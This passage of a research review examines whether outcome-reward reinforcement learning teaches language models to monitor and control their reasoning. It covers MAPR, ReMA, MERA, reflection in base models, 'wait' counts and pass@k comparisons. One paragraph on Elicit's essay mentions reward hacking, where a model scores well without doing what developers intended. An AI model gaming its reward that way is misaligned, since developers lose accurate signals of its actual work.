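*Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models* (Kim, Jang and Yang, 2026) introduces MAPR, a method that rewards a model for predicting its own performance. The model attempts each problem 16 times. In response to a separate prompt, it also predicts its success rate, the length of a correct answer and the mathematical concepts it will need. The reward for predicting a success rate of $\hat p$ when the true rate is $p$ is $0.01^{|p-\hat p|}$. Predicting 50% when the truth is 60% earns 0.63, while predicting 90% when the truth is 40% earns 0.1. The length prediction earns a point if it falls within the range of the model's correct answers, and the concept prediction earns more when the concepts appear more often in right answers than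 in wrong ones.

This trains monitoring directly, but the model makes its predictions separately and doesn't have to use them while solving. The largest gain was for a 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 7 points higher on six mathematics benchmarks than with GRPO. The advertised 83% gain on the 2025 AIME is relative, from 11.8% to 21.6%. The result was also fragile, since changing the constant in the reward from 0.01 to 0.005 left the model only about 1 point ahead of GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gain was 4.5 points over GRPO but only 1.7 over DAPO, a variant that discards questions on which every answer gets the same reward.

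*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two copies of a model. One writes a strategy and the other carries it out. Training alternates between them and rewards both mainly for a correct final answer. In the main experiments, the first copy writes its whole strategy before the second begins, so it can plan but can't respond to how the work is going. In another version, the copies take turns, so the first can respond, but training was unstable. With some settings, the model collapsed into repetition or empty replies.

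ReMA's average on seven mathematics benchmarks was 1.3 to 3.7 points above that of a single model trained by reinforcement learning. However, two of the benchmarks are very small, and Wan and colleagues used only one answer per problem. With the Qwen model, ReMA got four more answers right out of 30 on one exam and three more out of 40 on another. Without those seven answers, its average would have been below the single model's. ReMA also did slightly worse than the single Qwen model when the task was to judge other models' answers.

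MERA goes further in separating control from reasoning. In *From "Aha Moments" to Controllable Thinking*, Ha, Pu and colleagues (2025) cut reasoning traces at words such as "wait" and had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, assess the reasoning so far and write an instruction about what to do next. They fine-tuned smaller models on the combined text, then applied reinforcement learning to the control passages alone, rewarding the right format and resemblance to a reference passage, as judged by GPT-4o.

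A 7-billion-parameter model trained with MERA reached 76.0% accuracy using an average of 4,680 tokens. With the same fine-tuning followed by ordinary GRPO, it reached 74.7% using 6,078 tokens. The main benefit is shorter reasoning. Some of the accuracy gain may come from finishing in time, since the tests cut answers off at 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. MERA also trains the model to imitate a larger model's decisions about when to continue, which may not suit the smaller model's abilities.

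In *Metacognition as Reward*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) add points for listing the relevant knowledge and following a stated plan. GPT-5.1 wrote the lists of required knowledge, and a 397-billion-parameter model graded the answers. The 9-billion-parameter model being trained therefore had much more guidance than an outcome reward provides. Its average score on science and medical benchmarks was 2.6 points higher than when trained with DAPO.

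The table gives average accuracy on each method's own main benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Starting model | Outcome-reward baseline | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress reward | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Progress reward | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.0% | 47.1% |
| MAPR | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| MAPR | Qwen3-8B-Base | 51.2% | 55.7% |
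| MAPR with DAPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.3% | 55.0% |
| ReMA | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.5% | 26.7% |
| ReMA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| ReMA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.5% | 53.1% |
| MERA | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| Metacognition as Reward | Qwen3.5-9B | 65.0% | 67.6% |

### An objection to learning by trial and error

Elicit, a company that develops AI for scientific reasoning, makes a broader criticism in its essay *Against RL*. The essay calls reinforcement learning "System 1 learning" because each piece of data changes the model by a simple, fixed rule. GRPO fits this description because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

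The essay contrasts this with how a person might learn from a failed product launch. They could ask whether the feature was unwanted, confusingly designed or too slow, and use earlier tests to rule some of these out. A single failure could teach them a great deal, including which conclusions not to draw, whereas trial and error needs far more data. Elicit also expects trial and error to make models' reasoning harder to read and to encourage reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers intended.

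According to the essay, models like R1 already use System 2 methods when they answer questions, and reinforcement learning is likely to have many more successes before it fails. The essay criticizes how models learn, but this criticism is compatible with an outcome reward producing meta-reasoning, because a wasteful and risky training method could still produce a model that checks its work well. The essay leaves open how "System 2 learning" would work in practice.

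### Do the gains show that standard training fails?

These comparisons show that training can be improved, but not that an outcome reward fails to produce meta-reasoning. To show that, researchers would need to train a capable base model with an outcome reward for a long time, give it enough room to think, and find that its monitoring or control stopped improving while that of a model trained with another method kept improving.

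Some baselines were trained only briefly. In MAPR's main comparison, GRPO ran for 314 steps and used about 640,000 sampled answers, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. MAPR stayed ahead of GRPO when both had the same computing time, so it may well learn faster, but the experiment doesn't show how well GRPO would do after a much longer run. Other baselines may have been poor examples of outcome-reward training. ReMA's largest gain was for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered the model's average from 35.9% to 33.3%. ReMA's 37.0% was only about 1 point above the original model.

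Accuracy is also an indirect measure of meta-reasoning. Kim and colleagues tested MAPR more directly by comparing the models' predicted and actual success rates. With GRPO, the model predicted success rates above 80% throughout training, although its actual rate was much lower. With MAPR, the predictions fell and then tracked the actual rate. This is good evidence that an outcome reward alone doesn't teach a model to report its chances accurately. But GRPO never trained the model to answer the prompt that asked for these predictions, and a model could use signs of trouble in its reasoning without being able to turn them into a percentage.

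Standard training failed most clearly in the multiplication experiment, where rewarding only the final answer did little to encourage useful checking until the model had seen examples of it. Supporters of the view that reward needs the right starting point would also have predicted this result.

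## Where the reflective behaviour first appears

Researchers sampled R1-Zero's base model to find out how much of R1-Zero's reflection came before reinforcement learning. Others studied even earlier checkpoints of other models, from the middle of pretraining.

### Samples from DeepSeek's base model

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. They gave it 500 questions from MATH with R1-Zero's prompt template, searched its answers for self-reflection using both a keyword list and a language model, and found a fair amount. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, the model writes "awkward silence" as a stage direction, continues "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows. In another, it writes "Aha!" before what looks like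 a misuse of the formula for $\sin 3a$.

Nearly all the other base models tested also reflected, but DeepSeek-V3-Base is the most informative case. Most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero had started from Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen2.5 base models tested here answered every question even without a template, so their pretraining data probably included many questions paired with answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer without a template, which makes it closer to a plain predictor of text. However, its web data contained OpenAI answers, so it may have learned some of its reflective behaviour from them.

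R1-Zero's base model already reflected before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, so reinforcement learning made the behaviour more frequent but did not create it.

As with DeepSeek's word counts, some of the increase may come from longer answers. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO itself lengthens answers, because the usual version divides each answer's contribution by its length. Suppose two wrong answers have the same advantage, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000. Training then lowers the probability of each token in the long answer only a tenth as strongly, so it favours long wrong answers over short ones. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, wrong answers did not keep getting longer.

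### Planted errors during pretraining

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Essential AI (2025) looked for reflection much earlier, testing 40 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers took problems with correct worked solutions and, in most cases, had a stronger language model introduce small errors that led to a wrong answer. They then added "Wait," to the end of the flawed solution and let the checkpoint continue. They did this with six sets of problems covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. In a second version, they used the checkpoints' own wrong answers as the flawed solutions.

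The model recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, and from at least one of its own errors in 154 of 240. Accuracy after a planted error rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76. After 198 billion tokens, about a twentieth of its pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model continued one flawed solution with "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

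Recovering at least once is a low bar, as one of the problem sets has over 9,000 items. The scoring is also generous, because it counts every correct answer as reflection, even if the model never mentions the error and may have solved the problem afresh. By contrast, the test on the models' own errors was deliberately hard, because it kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had failed. With more pretraining, models acknowledged these errors more often (correlations of 0.49 to 0.88 across the six problem sets), but their ability to correct them improved less reliably (0.09 to 0.69).

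The researchers had added the "Wait," themselves, so they also tested its effect. On one set of school-level word problems, later checkpoints recovered more often than earlier ones even without it. Adding "Wait," raised accuracy further, but the benefit came from cases where the model went on to identify a mistake. In those cases, the model did about as well as when the researchers added "Wait, I made a mistake" instead. In the others, it did about as well as with no addition.

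These results show that a base model can correct some errors when someone prompts it to look again. But reinforcement learning depends on how often a model checks its work unprompted, and Xiang and colleagues found that this is rare.

### Why Qwen improved and Llama stalled

The best evidence that this unprompted rate matters comes from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025). They trained two 3-billion-parameter base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps with PPO, another policy-gradient algorithm. The task was Countdown, the same number game as in the e3 experiments. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, a solver could answer $(30-25+3)\times4$. The game requires search but very little mathematical knowledge.

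Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

To explain the gap, Gandhi and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, look for four behaviours in the answers:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into intermediate steps
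- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Verification and backtracking are the closest to monitoring and control as defined here, while the other two are mainly ways of planning a solution. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. As Qwen improved, it verified and backtracked more often, while Llama rarely did either at any point. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters also backtracked little, so greater size alone didn't remove the difference.

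The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers changed the behaviours while keeping the model the same. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, briefly fine-tuned Llama on these solutions, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. When the solutions included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had. When Llama had been fine-tuned on all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining.

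Two controls tested whether Llama had only learned to write more. One used examples with an empty chain of thought, and the other used meaningless placeholders as long as the real chains. With either, Llama reached only 30–35%, about the same as without fine-tuning. Qwen got worse after fine-tuning on the empty examples and stopped using the behaviours.

Llama did just as well after fine-tuning on examples that all ended in wrong answers, as long as they showed the behaviours, so it can't have been copying successful solutions. It apparently learned a way of searching from the examples, and the reward then reinforced the searches that succeeded.

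Fine-tuning on Countdown examples might have taught Llama something useful only in Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried changing its pretraining. Backtracking and verification were rare in the 200,000 documents they sampled from two collections of mathematical text. They selected one set of documents that contained the four behaviours and another that mostly didn't, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite each document as a question, some thoughts and an answer. Each set came to 8.3 million tokens, which is tiny for pretraining. Llama matched Qwen on Countdown after further pretraining on the set with the behaviours, but improved little after pretraining on the other set, so the format and the larger model's rewriting can't explain the result by themselves.

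This is strong evidence that early habits affect how much a model gains from an outcome reward, but weaker evidence that a model must have those habits at the start. The runs lasted 250 steps, whereas "wait" became common in R1-Zero only after step 8,000, so Llama might have begun to backtrack with much longer training. The study also covers only small models and a single game, which consists mostly of trying combinations and rejecting them.

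### Tracing the word "wait"

A word is easier to count reliably than a behaviour, and some developers publish enough checkpoints to show when a model starts using a particular word. *Inherited, Not Invented*, published in October 2026, tracks "wait" through the training of many open models, mostly using their answers to MATH-500. The paper treats the word as absent if a model writes it less than once per 20,000 tokens.

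The main result is that the word "wait" stayed below the threshold in 17 of 18 zero-RL runs from base models that lack it, although accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across the 18 runs. The runs cover nine Qwen2.5, Mistral and Qwen3 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. One run, Open-Reasoner-Zero, used "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

The researchers left out released models whose published accuracy they couldn't come close to reproducing. They adopted this rule after seeing some early results, which is a reason for caution, but without it the count would have been 22 of 23.

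| Starting model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy, before → after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Zero RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero RL (the researchers' own) | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Zero RL (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Zero RL (the researchers' own) | 41.2% → 84.1% | 0.02 → 0.03 |
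| Qwen3-4B-Base | Zero RL (General-Reasoner) | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after pretraining | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, final base model | Zero RL (released recipe) | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

The exception is General-Reasoner, a released recipe applied to Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to begin a correction such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Training can thus make a very rare word a regular one. Even so, if the base model's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, about one in 430 would contain the word, and a run that sampled 1,000 answers per step would produce it about twice per step. The researchers suggest that the word was latent in the model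 because a late stage of Qwen3's pretraining included more reasoning and synthetic data, though they don't know whether this included reasoning traces. The same recipe on the larger Qwen3-14B-Base stayed just below the threshold, at 0.04 per 1,000 tokens.

OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, and these show that the word appeared before reinforcement learning. Its rate stayed at or below 0.04 throughout the main part of pretraining and reached 4.03 after mid-training, whose data included reasoning traces. This places the change in mid-training but does not show which documents caused it. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces had a similar effect in other models. Of 14 models whose base did not use the word, 13 began to use it after this fine-tuning.

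### The same word under different recipes

Once a model uses the word, reinforcement learning with an outcome reward can make it more or less common, depending on the recipe, even when the base model is the same. The released zero-RL recipe for OLMo-3 raised the rate from about 5 to 12.7 uses per 1,000 tokens, after a peak of 17. Zero RL also raised it from 4.95 to 6.62 in MiMo-7B, another model whose base already used the word. But when the researchers trained the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, the rate fell to about 0.8 times its starting value, whereas the released recipe had raised it to about 1.6 times by the same step.

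In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which did not use the word "Wait", on 512 correct traces containing sentences that opened with it. The model then used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word did not appear once in about 3 million tokens, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had exceeded the length limit and received no reward, so training might have removed the word only by favouring short answers. But the word also almost disappeared when the researchers raised the limit from 3,072 tokens to 8,192.

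This looks like the opposite of what happened to Llama on Countdown, where reinforcement learning strengthened a newly taught habit. A likely reason is that the Countdown examples taught actual backtracking, which helps in that game, while the "wait" examples mainly taught a way to open sentences. The researchers could replace "Wait," with "Next," in the same traces for a comparison run, which suggests the word contributed little to the reasoning there.

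A different experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, also from October 2026, seems at first to contradict the main result. Zhang and colleagues, whose study of replacing single tokens came up earlier, report that zero RL raised the use of "wait" on AIME problems from 0.3 to about 5.7 times per response. The responses also became longer, averaging 3,248 tokens before training and 6,504 after, so the rates per 1,000 tokens are

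$$\frac{0.3}{3.248}\approx0.09\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{5.7}{6.504}\approx0.88$$

The increase is about tenfold per token, compared with nineteenfold per response. More importantly, the base model already used the word 0.3 times per response on these problems, above the threshold of 0.05. At that rate, a group of eight answers would contain two or three uses for the reward to reinforce. The result therefore fits the pattern in which reinforcement learning increases the frequency of a word that the model already uses.

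Zhang and colleagues' result still differs sharply from the run in *Inherited, Not Invented* that started from the same base model. In that run, the rate on MATH-500 started at 0.02, briefly reached 0.08 and ended at 0.03. AIME problems are harder, which may lead a model to express doubt more often. Zhang and colleagues also sampled at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and ended their prompt with a marker that opens a passage of thinking. The two teams trained on different problems as well. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, but whether a base model appears to lack a word depends partly on how it is tested.

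### Checking without the word

A model can check its work without writing "wait". Early in training on Countdown, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it simply tried one combination after another until it reached the target. A count of reflection markers would have fallen, even though Qwen must still have been comparing each result with the target. OLMo-2 models also recover from planted errors when nobody adds the word "wait", according to Essential AI's tests, yet *Inherited, Not Invented* found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model writes it only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens.

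Two models in the table were trained from Qwen2.5-32B. One learned from R1's traces, uses "wait" about three times per 1,000 tokens, and reaches 89.5% accuracy. The other, Open-Reasoner-Zero, almost never uses the word and is slightly more accurate, at 91.4%. This is strong evidence against the idea that using the word produces the gains.

The size of those gains is less certain, because some of the starting scores are artificially low. Before either recipe was applied, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 41.2% in one row of the table and 71.2% in another. Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts at 16.9% in the table, but Liu and colleagues measured 69.0% with no template. Much of the median gain of 42.9 points therefore probably comes from learning to answer in the expected format. But Qwen3-4B-Base still reached 84.1%, about 13 points above its higher starting score, with almost no use of "wait".

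Word counts can't show whether the models that improved without "wait" were checking their work in some other way. In the researchers' own Qwen2.5-Math runs, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace "wait". Almost all the reflective sentence openings they tracked were "however", which has many other uses. The models may have been checking silently, as Qwen did on Countdown, or they may have become more accurate with little checking of any kind. If they did little checking, an outcome reward can greatly improve reasoning without producing much meta-reasoning.

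The word "wait" can also appear without reflection. A panel with PhD-level training judged 27 uses of "wait" from OLMo-3 after mid-training and found that only 15 were reflective. By the end of zero RL, the model sometimes used the word to restate something already correct, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1." But the word still appeared more often after a mistake in a test with injected errors, so it had not become meaningless.

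The panel also labelled 60 sentences from OLMo-3's base model and a late stage of its zero RL, without knowing which were which. The share they labelled as revising something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. The sample is small, and the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 36%, but the rise suggests that training increased actual revision as well as the use of a word. A language model labelling the same sentences wrongly found a fall, from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it labelled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. A second language model agreed with the panel. Gandhi and colleagues also used a language model to count behaviours, so their comparison of Qwen and Llama before training could contain similar errors. Their finding that examples of backtracking helped Llama is more reliable, because it depends on Countdown scores, which a program can check.

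## Whether training lets a model solve problems the base model cannot

A model that checks its work more often after training may still solve only problems that the base model could solve with enough attempts. To test this, researchers give both models the same large number of attempts at each problem and compare their pass@k. If training produced discovery rather than sharpening, the trained model would solve problems that the base model misses every time.

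### Where the curves cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of this kind. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six sets of mathematics problems, before and after zero RL. Each model had up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the set.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On one problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

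Results were similar on programming problems and problems with images, although the models in those tests had been instruction-tuned before reinforcement learning. In one block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent without adding new patterns of reasoning. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked only two AIME problems. Fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model on R1's traces, by contrast, raised its whole pass@k curve, so pass@k can detect an improvement at large k.

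The evidence that training actually narrows what a model can solve is more mixed. In a further experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 69.1% of the new problems and the trained models 67.0% to 69.7%, which is hardly a change. A clear decline appeared only as the GRPO run went on:

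| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones. By the end of this period, at 128 problems per step, the model had gone through its training set about 29 times. So the decline may come more from overtraining on a small set than from outcome rewards in general. A KL penalty didn't cause it, because this run had none. Adding a small one made pass@128 much lower.

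### Right answers by luck

With hundreds of attempts, a model can give the right answer without having solved the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random is right once in 1,000 attempts. Its chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts is

$$1-0.999^{1024}\approx 64\%$$

With about 1,000 attempts per problem, random guessing among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would "solve" about 19 problems on a 30-problem exam, as many as the trained model solved in the AIME comparison. With 128 attempts, it would have a 12% chance of solving each problem.

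Guessing can bias the comparison even though language models don't guess uniformly, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied. Suppose that neither model can solve a problem with 1,000 possible answers. Over 1,024 attempts, the base model reaches 300 different answers through faulty reasoning, and the trained model reaches 30. If the correct answer is as likely to be among them as any other number, the base model will be counted as solving the problem 30% of the time and the trained model 3%. The base model would then seem able to solve more problems only because its guesses are more varied.

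Yue and colleagues tried to rule out reduced variety as the explanation by sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, so that its output was about as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Reduced variety therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though the trained model's answers could still be less varied even if its wording was not.

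They also checked whether the models' reasoning was sound. Each model had 25 school-level word problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25, and the trained model to 23 of its own. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the base model sometimes got right without reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model reached the right answer on seven, and its reasoning was sound in five of the six clear cases. The trained model reached the right answer on six and reasoned soundly on four. So base models can solve some hard problems with sound reasoning, but these numbers are too small to show which model solves more.

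Reading solutions is also less reliable than it sounds. One of the base model's solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct is for a problem about a town whose residents own up to four kinds of thing. The task is to find how many own all four. The model first gets a negative number, writes that this is impossible, and starts again. Its second attempt leads to 900 = 1924, which it also rejects. The third gives the right answer, 73, but only by luck, because the model adds up the owners to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the two errors cancel. The base model did reject two impossible results and change course, which looks like simple monitoring and control.

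A better remedy is to use tasks that are hard to solve by guessing, such as programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming. That result is the best reply to the guessing objection, although those trained models were not trained with zero RL.

### Longer training and help from a teacher

Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result. Their longest run lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) for the opposing view. *ProRL* argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling.

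Early in the training of the trillion-parameter Ring-Zero model, Tang and colleagues found that pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as discovery followed by sharpening. However, they describe the newly found patterns as dormant in the base model, so they mean something weaker by "discovery" than this report does. Some of the early rise may also have come from the model learning to finish answers in a form that the grader accepts. Pass@1024 may have levelled off because the model had reached its limit, or because few solvable problems remained in the test.

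Du and colleagues took 29 school-level word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, then sampled the original model 64 times on each. It solved all 29 at least once. But it was already right in 23.5% of single attempts, and it succeeded within four attempts in 60% of cases. The researchers had counted a problem as wrong if the model failed when always choosing its likeliest next token, and one such failure is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. The test is good evidence of sharpening on easy problems, but it included no problems hard enough to show whether training lets the model discover new solutions.

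On very hard problems, GRPO often provides no training signal because every answer in the group is wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, address this by adding a small number of solutions written by a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they sample the model up to 256 times per problem to find problems it rarely or never solves. They fine-tune the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 of these, then run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

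Averaged across five models, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226, but they no longer solved 38 that the starting models had solved. The effect of ordinary GRPO varied widely. It lowered pass@256 by 18 points for a Llama model on MATH-500 but raised it by 24 for Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, slightly more than the curriculum did.

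There are several reasons to treat the gain with caution:

- A random guesser would solve 23% of AIME problems in 256 attempts, and Cai and colleagues report no check of the reasoning.
- For one model, they count 86 unsolved problems before training, but the pass@256 scores they print imply 53.
- Some starting scores are suspiciously low. A model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's traces got only 15.2% on MATH-500, so part of the improvement may come from finishing answers or putting them in the required box, which the teacher's solutions demonstrate.

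Cai and colleagues calculate that a model failing all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 9% of groups of eight attempts would contain a right answer, so the model could still learn from the problem under ordinary GRPO.

The method as a whole isn't standard, although its reinforcement learning is. The teacher is prompted to stop about halfway to verify its work, explore an alternative approach, and check that the argument is coherent. The fine-tuning therefore demonstrates much of the behaviour that an outcome reward is supposed to produce by itself. It's also unclear how much the reward added, because the comparison includes no model that had only the fine-tuning. The result fits better with the view that reward needs the right starting point than with the view that reward alone is enough.

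### Combining skills the model already has

Another weakness of exam problems is that nobody knows exactly what the base model saw in pretraining. Synthetic tasks let researchers choose which skills a model learns before reinforcement learning and test whether it can combine them afterward.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model to predict the output of individual functions on strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations such as $g(f(\text{abc}))$, which is ccbbaa if $f$ reverses a string and $g$ doubles each letter. This taught the model to handle pairs of functions it had not seen together and chains longer than any in training. The ability carried over to a different task for which the model knew only the separate skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues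 add in a blog post on the same work that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them.

They also argue that pass@k makes training look like mere reranking only on tasks where the base model already does well. On MATH-500, for example, the Qwen2.5-7B base model that Yue's team used solves 96.2% of the problems within 256 attempts, so training could add little.

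In other experiments, reinforcement learning failed to teach models to combine skills when they had seen no combined examples. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-part algebra problems during fine-tuning learned to solve problems with three to five parts. Without any combined examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar failure on chains of four string functions, where direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. After supervised training on combinations, the model started at about 40% on one version of the task and 48% on another, and reinforcement learning raised these to about 50% and 61%.

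The length of the training problems may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right 30% of the time. It solves a two-step problem in 9% of attempts, so about half of all groups of eight attempts contain a success. It solves a four-step problem in 0.8% of attempts, so only about 6% of groups contain one. Yuan's team trained on simple combinations, while the runs that failed used problems with three to five parts or four functions. Abdulsalam and colleagues suggest another explanation, that Yuan's team started from a large pretrained model that may already have had some ability to combine steps.

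The choice of training problems matters in more familiar tasks too. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training on separate data-structure skills with training on tasks that combine them, and concluded that learning the skills in isolation was not enough. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69.4%, against 40.3% for one trained on the original problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers than they had seen in training and build expressions of unfamiliar shapes.

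These successes all involve new arrangements of known steps. *OMEGA* (2025) also tested problems that require a different strategy from the one the model had practised, and accuracy on these problems stayed near zero in most cases after reinforcement learning.

### A task where researchers can check every step

The clearest case of training letting a model solve new problems comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, who pretrained a small transformer from scratch on an invented language. The language's rules replace a letter with a string or a string with a letter, such as "dff" with "b". In pretraining, the model saw long sequences of these replacements, made one at a time. GRPO then trained it to shorten a word to a single target letter within 256 tokens, rewarding only correctly formatted answers that ended in the right letter.

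The hardest problems needed too many steps to fit within the limit. The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems in both groups with 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" into "a" in one step. Merged steps started to become more common around training step 5,000 and outnumbered single replacements by about training step 12,500.

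The reward didn't check whether each replacement was valid, so the model could have used invalid ones without losing reward. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check every line. They found that the trained model increasingly used valid shortcuts and rarely used invalid ones. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers produced many more invalid shortcuts. That method trains the model to copy every step of a successful answer, including any invalid ones, while GRPO also lowers the probability of steps that are common in failed answers.

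Pretraining mattered here as well. The model learned shortcuts well only if its pretraining data contained runs of consecutive shortening steps. It did much worse when the data had the same number of shortening steps but fewer in a row.

The result also held for a real language model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers taught it to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, using invented names for the gates, and then applied GRPO. With 16 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels beyond the length limit. The starting model rarely solved any of these problems, even with 1,024 attempts. Every success used a valid shortcut. In seven of nine circuits, the trained model correctly applied a shortcut that training had neither shown nor required.

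This is strong evidence that an outcome reward can produce solutions that the starting model would almost never sample. But the starting model failed on these problems mainly because of the length limit. It knew the individual steps and might have solved many of the problems if allowed longer outputs, and training taught it a shorter way of doing something familiar.

### What pass@k can show about control

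A model can also learn to manage its existing skills better without solving any new problems at large k. Suppose a base model knows several methods for a type of problem and picks the right one in 10% of attempts. If training raises this to 90%, pass@1 rises too, but pass@100 barely changes. The entire gain comes from choosing the right method more often, so a lack of improvement at large k does not refute the claim that training improved meta-reasoning.

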